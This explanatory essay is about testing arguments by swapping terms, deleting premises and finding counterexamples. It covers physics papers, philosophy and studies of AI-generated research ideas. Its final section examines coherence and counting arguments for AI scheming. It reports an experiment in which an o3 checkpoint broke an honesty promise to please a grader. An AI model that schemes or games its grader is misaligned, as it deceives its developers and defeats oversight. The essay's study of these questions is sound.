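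These were informal trials with models about a year old, and current models may well do better. Human readers had trouble with the paper too, since it passed peer review. While writing, Hsu had used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max to check one another's work, which is a reasonable way to catch slips in a calculation, but the derivation of the criterion didn't contain that kind of slip.

### An AI-proposed formula that held up

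*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) contains a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use an amplitude to calculate how likely a given interaction is. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus. Physicists often presumed that amplitudes with exactly one minus gluon were zero at tree level, the simplest approximation.

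The usual argument that the amplitudes are zero relies on a mathematical choice that is available for most momenta. The choice is unavailable when the momenta line up in a special way, which can happen in a spacetime with two time dimensions or if the momenta are complex numbers. The old conclusion therefore depended on the momenta, and in this special case the amplitudes turn out not to be zero.

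The physicists had worked out these amplitudes for up to six gluons, where the expression had 32 terms, but could not find a simple general formula. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed one for a particular range of momenta, in which the amplitude, apart from some standard factors, is always 1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then ran for 12 hours and proved it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the group spent a week checking the solution by hand. They compared it with the standard recursive method for calculating amplitudes and confirmed that it obeys Weinberg's soft theorem, which governs how an amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

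Other papers have since built on the result. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends it to gravity, and *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) treats it as confirming an earlier conjecture. Miller accepts it in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), but was also working with Guevara on another paper. Guevara reports in *Gluons and Knots* (2026) that many boundaries in the original, more complicated expression have no physical meaning, which affects the expression's form but not its correctness.

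The gluon formula had to match answers that physicists already knew, and Hsu's criterion faced a similar test. Gisin had shown that Weinberg's nonlinear theory allows faster-than-light messages, yet the theory passed the criterion. That should have worried anyone who expected it to rule out nonlinear theories. Hsu noticed the problem but added the argument about microcausality instead of narrowing the conclusion.

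Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) and other posts on the same blog discuss two later cases. Claude calculated a six-particle amplitude to nine loops, a very high order of approximation, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated the answer. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist, used GPT-6 Astra to extend a method for putting certain particles on a lattice, a grid that stands in for continuous spacetime. Woit doesn't dispute Craig's proof, but he thinks researchers had largely abandoned the approach for good reason. A dependence check can't resolve this disagreement because it is about whether the result matters.

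### The same check on prose

A reviewer can make similar changes to an essay. The easiest is to swap the key term for a rival. Suppose someone argues that students should take notes by hand, because taking notes forces them to decide what matters, and people remember what they have decided matters. The argument reads just as well with "on a laptop" in place of "by hand", so it only supports taking notes. To favour handwriting, the author has to add something, perhaps that people type fast enough to copy a lecture word for word without deciding anything. The swap then fails, because nobody writes that fast by hand, and the author has made a claim about typing that someone could test.

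Another change is to delete a premise and check whether any later sentence no longer follows. Baez did something like this when he removed the pendulum from the Bogdanovs' claim and found that what was left was still true. Easwaran's suspicious submissions would fail in the same way, because they set up formal machinery and never used it. An author may give two independent reasons for a conclusion, which will then survive the loss of either one, so the reviewer should ask only whether the deletion weakens the case.

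The reviewer can also apply the same reasoning to a case where the answer is known, as Hawkins did with the squares whose sides had negative length. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the greatest conceivable being, that a being which exists is greater than one which exists only in the mind, and that God must therefore exist. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that the greatest conceivable island exists.

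Gaunilo could test the argument without knowing whether God exists, because he needed only a case on which everyone agreed. That makes this version of the check especially useful for conceptual questions. Anselm replied that the reasoning works only for God, and some later defenders have added that an island, unlike God, could always be improved. An author whose argument fails the check has to name the relevant difference between the two cases and show where the argument uses it.

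An unchanged verdict counts against an argument only if the author says that the swapped feature makes the difference. A proof that whales have lungs because all mammals do works equally well for dogs, and is still valid. A swap can also make a text sound worse without affecting its logic. An essay in favour of "nudging" people towards healthy food will sound sinister if the word becomes "manipulating", even if every step still follows, so the reviewer has to judge the argument by its steps.

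A referee who doesn't know enough to make the change can ask the author to make it. Nobody at *Physics Letters B* needed to know the answer before asking Hsu what result the criterion would give for a linear, nonlocal Hamiltonian.

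## Using counterexamples, and telling repair from progress

Philosophers usually test a definition or a general claim by looking for a counterexample, a case where it fails. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests justice means paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane, goes mad, and then wants it back. Returning the weapon would pay the debt, but it wouldn't be just.

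In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) describe how the method continues. Whoever proposed the definition repairs it, someone finds a counterexample to the new version, and the process repeats. Graduate students in philosophy sometimes play this as a game to pass the time.

Cephalus's definition is too broad because it counts returning the weapon as just when it is unjust. The definition "a bird is an animal that flies" is too narrow because it leaves out penguins. A counterexample is valid only if the definition implies what the critic says it implies, and that implication is wrong. One definition in Drucker and Mahowald's study required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and a critic objected that a rural family's nearest neighbours might be two miles away. The raters rejected this counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside, so the definition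 already covered these neighbours.

A valid counterexample may be unimportant. The raters also scored importance, from 1 for a trivial edge case to 5 for one that reveals a fundamental flaw. The weapon would presumably score high, because Cephalus had overlooked the harm that paying a debt can do, and it is easy to think of similar cases, such as returning car keys to a drunk friend. A bread bowl, which came up in the study as a counterexample to a definition of "sandwich", is unlikely to reveal a deep mistake about sandwiches.

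Cephalus could have added "unless the lender has gone mad", but that exception wouldn't cover the car keys. His son Polemarchus, who takes over the argument, says instead that we owe it to our friends to do them good. This explains why you should keep the weapon, and it also applies to cases that don't involve loans. Polemarchus adds that we owe our enemies harm, which Socrates attacks next. The new definition is also wrong, but the discussion has made progress.

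### Fifty rounds of counterexample and repair

Drucker and Mahowald had language models play the game. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of ten nouns, such as "friend", and ten verbs, such as "to lie". One copy of a model then looked for a counterexample, and another repaired the definition. The second copy was told not to change the concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

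In the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the others, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, played both sides for ten rounds. In half the chains of each kind, the models could see all earlier rounds, which made almost no difference to the quality of their counterexamples.

Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32 per cent as valid, while Opus accepted 60 per cent of the same set. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted.

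Cohen's kappa between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, averaging about 0.27. This is somewhat higher than the 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal referees, though judging a single counterexample is a much narrower task. Kappa between Opus and the human majority was 0.42, but a majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so this doesn't make Opus a better judge than the humans. Opus seems to largely agree with people about which counterexamples are better, but to have a lower standard for accepting them.

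The chain for "game" shows where the standards differ. It began with "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a professional poker player who plays while stressed and not enjoying the game. All five people and Opus accepted it, since poker is still a game when a player is miserable. A model repaired the definition, and the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. This works only if such make-believe is a game and the new definition excludes it. Four of the five people said it isn't a game, but Opus said it is, citing ordinary usage, developmental psychologists and game theorists.

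If the next model accepts the objection, it has to widen the definition to include make-believe, and four of the five raters would think the new definition worse. Bad counterexamples can therefore damage a good definition, and in the long chains most of the counterexamples were bad. Over 50 rounds in the mixed chains, the share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off.

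Fewer valid counterexamples could mean that the definitions improved, since a better definition is harder to refute. But if they had kept improving, their accuracy ratings should have kept rising too, unless the five-point scale was too coarse to show it. It seems more likely that the models ran out of good objections and went on repairing definitions in response to bad ones. The Opus chains also sometimes made and undid the same change repeatedly. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles was added and removed about four times in ten rounds.

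The experiment has several limits. Current models might do better, since they are much stronger than the ones used for the 50 rounds. Opus supplied all the ratings for those rounds, so even the 9 per cent is probably too high. Drucker and Mahowald also had no chains produced by people for comparison. They point out that philosophers have improved their analyses of causation over many years of this kind of work, but those philosophers were not asked to produce 50 repairs in quick succession.

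The philosopher Timothy Williamson says people make the same mistakes. In *Heuristics* (2023), he compares bad counterexamples to fool's gold, which can deceive anyone who trusts a first impression. People who let a single counterexample refute a theory can abandon a true theory because of one mistake. They could instead adjust the theory to fit the mistaken counterexample. According to *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, Williamson worries that philosophers who do this end up with theories too flexible to explain anything. Statisticians call this overfitting. A curve with enough bends can pass through any ten points, but it will probably miss the eleventh.

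### Lakatos on repairs that explain and repairs that only defend

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied good and bad repairs in mathematics, where they are easier to tell apart. His main example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), was a formula for solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

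V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 is 2. But a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A picture frame made of four pieces with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

The simplest repair is to restrict the formula to "normal" solids, without hollows or tunnels. This removes both counterexamples, but the formula now covers fewer solids. Anyone who keeps repairing it this way will end up saying only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. The restriction also excludes some solids that have a tunnel but still obey the formula.

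Mathematicians eventually found a better repair. If no face has a hole in it, you count 2 for each separate surface and subtract 2 for each tunnel. The hollow cube has an outer and an inner surface, so it should give 4. The picture frame has one surface and one tunnel, so it should give 0. The theory now predicts both former counterexamples. It also predicts that a frame with two windows gives −2, although nobody had to raise that case as an objection.

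Lakatos later drew a similar contrast in science. When a prediction fails, scientists often keep the core of their theory and change some other assumption, and Lakatos thought they were entitled to. He called a series of such changes progressive if it led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if it didn't. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where to look, and found Neptune in 1846. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. He argued that its followers had explained away one failed prediction after another without ever making a surprising one that succeeded.

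On Lakatos's account, a single bad repair is not enough to condemn a theory. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but astronomers never found a planet that explained it. Lakatos thought they were still right to keep Newton's theory until they had Einstein's. He also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover.

A reviewer can test a revised definition on new cases, even when the question is conceptual and there is no predicted observation to check. Before reading the revision, the reviewer writes down a few cases that nobody has raised yet and on which most people would agree, then checks what the revision implies about them. A patched definition will usually do no better on these cases than the old one did. The cases need to be clear because even trained raters often disagree about unclear ones.

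In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which does well on such cases. The miserable poker player fits, because poker's rules make it harder than necessary to get the other players' money. The definition also explains something unrelated to whether games are fun, which is why a golfer who carries the ball to the hole isn't playing golf. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that games have no single feature in common, and Suits did not end that dispute. But his definition is fewer than ten words long, and critics can test it on cases of their own.

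### Carnap's criteria for replacing a concept

Sometimes the ordinary concept is too vague for any definition to fit it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing such a concept with a more precise one, which he called explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives his four criteria for a good replacement:

- **Similarity.** It can do the work for which people needed the old concept.
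- **Exactness.** Its rules of use are clear, if possible as part of a precise language such as mathematics.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state general laws or connects the subject to theories that already work.
- **Simplicity.** It is no more complicated than the other three criteria require.

These criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. People once counted whales as fish. Biologists stopped because a concept of fish that excludes whales is more useful to them, even though it is less similar to the old one. Judged by counterexamples alone, the biologists' definition would have failed because it excludes whales. A reviewer should find out whether an author means to describe a concept or replace it, because a counterexample counts for much less against a replacement.

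Carnap's own work on "confirmation" shows what fruitfulness can mean for a conceptual question. Some plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two meanings of "confirms". Evidence E may make hypothesis H likely, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. Or it may make H more likely than it was, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A positive test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1 to 15 per cent confirms it only in the second sense. Some of the assumptions behind the paradox are true of one meaning and some of the other, so the paradox disappears once you separate the two meanings.

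The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept to solve a philosophical problem serves only "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is confused, and go away when the language is clearer. He has a good case with confirmation, because the new concepts explain how the old paradox arose. But an author who swaps a hard concept for an easy one could give the same answer. Strawson's objection holds if the new concept can't do what people wanted the old one to do.

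### Turing's analysis of computation

Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation does well by both Lakatos's standard and Carnap's. Mathematicians wanted to know whether there was a fixed method for deciding if any given statement of formal logic is provable. Producing such a method would show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires first saying what a method is. Nobody had a convincing general account of that.

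Turing began with a person calculating on paper. That person can take in only a few symbols at a glance and has only a limited number of distinguishable states of mind. At each step, the symbols and the state of mind together determine what the person writes, where they look next and what state they go into. Turing then described an imaginary machine with the same limits, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. He claimed that such a machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules.

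Turing's analysis meets Carnap's criteria. It is similar to the old concept because Turing based it on what people do when they calculate. It is exact enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, and the machine is simple enough to explain in a paragraph. It was also very fruitful. Turing proved that no such machine can decide which statements of logic are provable. He also showed that a single machine can imitate any other, given the other's instructions on its tape, which is the principle behind a programmable computer.

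Mathematicians already knew a large family of calculable functions, the primitive recursive ones. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that anyone can calculate by rule but that lies outside this family, so the family is too narrow to define what can be calculated. A mere patch would have added Ackermann's function to the family, but the same kind of reasoning would then have produced another counterexample. Turing's definition covers Ackermann's function without mentioning it. In the 90 years since, nobody has found a generally accepted example of a calculation that a person could do by rule and a Turing machine could not.

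The American logician Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition of computability that looked very different, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. That is strong evidence that both had found something real. Such evidence isn't available for most conceptual questions. Nobody can prove, for example, that two definitions of justice coincide. Turing's success is also a case chosen with hindsight. A reviewer in 1936 could have seen the theorem and that the definition was exact, but could only have guessed at most of the later uses.

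### Whether the idea is new

Church had also published the negative answer about logic shortly before Turing did. A referee who looked only at the main result could have rejected Turing's paper as unoriginal and missed the analysis of calculation, which was new. Referees also make the opposite mistake and accept an old result as new, as they apparently did with Hsu's paper.

Experimenters can use AI-written research ideas to study how well people judge novelty. In one early study, experts rated a model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents, some newly generated and others showcased by earlier projects. They judged that 18 had copied or borrowed heavily from existing work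 without acknowledgement. The source papers' authors confirmed this for 12 documents, or 24 per cent of the 50. Most of the other source authors could not be reached.

One of the showpieces proposed building a "resonance graph" to measure a language model's uncertainty. Another paper had already described the same method, calling the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", but the reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed. A plain restatement would have helped, because the two methods look alike without the special vocabulary.

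Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling the experts to expect plagiarism may have led them to exaggerate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more on a five-point scale. The experts didn't look for plagiarism in any human-written proposals, so the study can't show that AI copies more than people do. It does show that reviewers looking for a source find things that reviewers scoring novelty miss.

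Software was of limited help in detecting plagiarism. When Gupta and Pruthi gave a model deliberately plagiarised proposals along with their sources, it detected the copying about 89 per cent of the time. When the model had to search for the sources itself, that rate fell to between 51 and 69 per cent. Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it was tested on.

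In a follow-up, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the novelty checks that automated research systems use. They disguised published papers as 380 new proposals and gave each check a short list of earlier papers that included the source. They then removed the source from the list, which tested whether the verdicts depended on it. One program rejected all 380 proposals with the source listed and 359 without it, so it had apparently been rejecting nearly everything.

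Liu and colleagues got much better results by splitting each proposal into its claims and comparing each claim with earlier work. Their program caught 97 per cent of the disguised papers and wrongly rejected only 1.5 per cent of a set of ideas that researchers later published. It also let through 91 of 100 new proposals that contained one borrowed contribution, as a fair referee should have done with Turing's paper. But the program always had the right paper on its list, and finding that paper is the hard part for a reviewer, as the fall from 89 per cent in the earlier experiment suggests.

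### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A new idea may still be a bad one. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one research idea about language models. An AI system wrote 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote the other 19. Each researcher received a random idea within their preferred topic and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with the average scores reviewers gave the same ideas before they were carried out.

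| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas began ahead on every measure and ended behind. With so few projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on all four measures. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. They are better evidence that reviewers seriously overrated the AI ideas when they had only read descriptions of them.

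The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards they noticed missing comparisons, high costs and weak results. The fall in the novelty score is harder to explain, because running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Perhaps reviewers could see more clearly from a finished paper what the idea was and how close it was to earlier work.

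Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) later automated the experiments in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, using a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the code and shows the model the results. Within ten rounds, the system found a way to train a small model to score 69.4 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 48.0 per cent for the standard method and slightly less than 69.4 per cent for the best solution from a graduate class. On a second task, it nearly halved the time needed to train a model, though the best human solution was still about nine times faster. The models didn't need to be good judges of their own ideas, because the system tested those ideas by experiment.

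Another approach is to wait and see what other researchers publish. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared AI-written ideas with papers published over the following 30 months. Among 100 ideas from a system that had searched the literature, those a model judge rated more novel were somewhat less likely to resemble later influential papers (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that the judge overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel. That may be right, since many of the overrated ideas were grand and vague. But original ideas are less likely to resemble what others publish, so even a perfect judge of novelty could produce this result.

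Reviewers of conceptual work are always in the same position as the experts who read only the descriptions, and they may make the same generous assumption when a paper says that a new framework will clarify a debate. To guard against this, they can ask the author for a worked case. They can also give the paper's definition to two people who haven't talked to the author and ask both to classify the same ten cases. If the answers differ widely, the definition is less exact than it looks.

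Judging novelty doesn't depend on an experiment, so the lessons about it carry over more directly. The reviewer should restate each main claim in plain words, assume that someone has made it before, and search for it under other names, especially in philosophy, where the same idea often has several. For example, a search for Dennett's "deepity" wouldn't find Shackel's "Troll's Truism".

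## Applying the tests to arguments about agency and alignment

People have long cited two short arguments for expecting trouble from advanced AI. The coherence argument is that an AI nobody can exploit must pursue goals. The counting argument is that an AI trained to behave well is probably only pretending. No experiment could test either argument when people first made it, and careful researchers still disagree about both.

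### Whether an AI that avoids exploitation must have goals

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls the coherence argument "surprisingly simple". It starts from a trick called a money pump. Suppose someone prefers cocoa to tea, coffee to cocoa, and tea to coffee, and will pay a cent to swap a drink for one they prefer. Starting with tea, they pay for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again. They now have the tea they started with and three cents less, and a trader can repeat the cycle until their money runs out.

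An agent that avoids all such losses supposedly has to act as if it were maximising expected utility. That is, it must act as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If A has a utility of 10, B of 4 and C of 0, an even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to B for certain.

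Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the premises. With the conclusion that people usually go on to draw, they are:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
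3. So we can represent such an AI as maximising expected utility.
4. Anything we can represent that way pursues goals, which give it reasons to gain resources and resist being shut down.
5. So sufficiently advanced AI will pursue goals.

The restatement test shows a problem with the fourth line, because "maximises expected utility" doesn't rule out any case. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed this out in 2018, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also explains it. If we give the whole history of everything an agent ever does a utility of 1, and every other history 0, then the agent has maximised its utility. This works for a robot that twitches until its battery dies. It even works for the person who pays to go round in circles, if they value the trading and not the drink and the money they end up with.

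The claim does rule out some behavior if utilities can attach only to outcomes, such as how much money the AI controls at the end of the year. The twitching robot no longer qualifies, and an AI that does qualify might well be dangerous. But the premises about exploitation don't restrict what an agent cares about, and a person who enjoys circular trades isn't exploited by them. So the claim is trivial on one reading and alarming but unsupported on the other, like Dennett's deepities. Shah's point shows that the argument needs another premise, that the AI will care about outcomes, but it leaves open whether advanced AI will have goals.

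### What the theorems assume

Thornley's objection is to the first premise. The best-known theorem behind it comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
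- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both options doesn't reverse the preference.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Their theorem is not about exploitation or dominated strategies. Thornley checked the other theorems people had cited and found that none of them supplied the premise either.

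| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing out |
| Dutch book arguments | People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are sure to lose | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
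| Complete class | An agent avoids dominated strategies only if it maximises expected utility | Any reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Thornley argues that an agent can choose between two things without preferring one or being indifferent, so having to choose doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make you prefer that pile. It probably wouldn't, in which case you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

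Philosophers have proposed a money pump for agents with gaps too:

1. You have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album for them. You prefer neither, so you might accept.
2. Someone then offers you the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again you prefer neither, so you might accept.
3. You now have the egg alone, although you could have kept the egg and the dollar.

Unlike the tea drinker's preferences, yours allow these two trades without requiring them. Thornley points out that you can protect yourself by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have traded the egg and the dollar for the album, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album, which you considered no worse than what you gave up. Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows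 which trades are coming and it can think ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for the other three assume completeness.

### What the replies leave standing

Shah answered Thornley in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no series of switches leaves it where it started but with less money. Then if it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it would not go from Z back to X unless someone paid it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

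After a few more exchanges, they agreed on the mathematics. Both accept that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to be sure of avoiding dominated strategies. Shah thought Thornley's definition of a "coherence theorem" was odd, and that readers shouldn't expect a summary in English to list every assumption. That is fair in general, but here the missing assumptions were a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Others still dispute whether incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth has argued that they do, and critics have challenged his argument.

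Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that coherence puts pressure on an AI to become goal-directed but doesn't guarantee that it will. Others argue that if developers reward an AI for what it achieves on long tasks, they are likely to get one that cares about achieving things. Shah agrees that there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but says they don't come from coherence. Those arguments may well be right, but they depend on facts about how developers build AI systems, which don't follow from a theorem about preferences.

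### Whether most possible goals lead to scheming

A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power later and use it for aims of its own. Carlsmith gave a counting argument for expecting this in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, which Belrose and Pope (2024) quote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
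2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, scoring well now helps it to get its way later.
3. So there are "more" schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer, so unless we know a reason training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

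Both versions pass the restatement test, because even the loose one contradicts a view that some people hold. It implies that we shouldn't be almost certain that training won't produce schemers, but Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Their main objection applies the same reasoning to a case where everyone knows the answer, as Gaunilo did with his island. A neural network that has learned from examples can generalise, getting new cases right, or overfit, fitting the examples but failing elsewhere. It needs a fairly specific rule to generalise, but an overfitting network can do almost anything on new cases, so there are "more" ways to overfit. By that reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

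In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The network could in principle give any of 19,999 answers for each of the other pairs, so the number of functions that fit the training examples has more than 430 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of those functions get even half of the remaining sums right, yet networks trained on this problem generalise. Networks that fail to generalise are also possible, since another group deliberately trained some that fitted their examples almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new ones.

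So even if there is more of something, it doesn't follow that training will probably find it. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat possibilities as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any. The answer this rule gives depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

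- If you pick the line's two ends at random on the edge, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

"Random" has no definite meaning here until someone says how to draw the line. The same is true of "a random goal that scores well in training".

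### What to count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and other defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways of building a network or program, because many different programs can behave identically. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A simple rule that takes 5 bits to write leaves 15 bits free, so 32,768 (2¹⁵) programs follow it. A list of memorised answers that takes 15 bits leaves only 5 free, so 32 programs contain it. Even if there are a hundred such lists, about ten times as many programs follow the simple rule as contain one of the lists.

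This way of counting predicts that networks generalise, which they do, so the objection about overfitting no longer works. But the conclusion about scheming no longer follows unless schemers are simpler to build. One commenter argued that they are, because a program that has to pursue one particular goal needs a longer description than one that can pursue any goal. A schemer, however, has to both work out what its trainers want and keep track of its own aim, which takes computation that an honest model doesn't need. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands real networks well enough to do the count.

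Carlsmith replied differently, with an analogy. Suppose you know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. You would think he probably had Chinese food. Then you learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have misled you about the golf, but you would hardly conclude that the restaurant counts are no evidence about his dinner. Likewise, Carlsmith thinks the fact that networks don't overfit needn't change our minds much about scheming.

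This is a good reply to the claim that counting is worthless, but the example relies partly on what we know about cities. A thousand Chinese restaurants stay open only if a lot of people eat in them, so their number is evidence of what people like, whereas the number of possible goals isn't evidence of what training favours. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that such arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI. In a reply to a commenter, the author compares this with biology. Most possible DNA strings that would produce something as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet mice have legs because evolution favoured legs.

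The strict version of the argument therefore fails. The looser version gives a reason not to dismiss scheming before looking at the evidence, and it raises the better question of what training favours.

### Turning part of the question into an experiment

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so watching a model won't show which kind it is.

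Højmark and colleagues' method is in effect a dependence check on a model. They take two copies and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and measure

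gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The testers don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and do what it thinks they want.

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. As OpenAI explains, a model that learns only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

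They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, a gap of 16 points.

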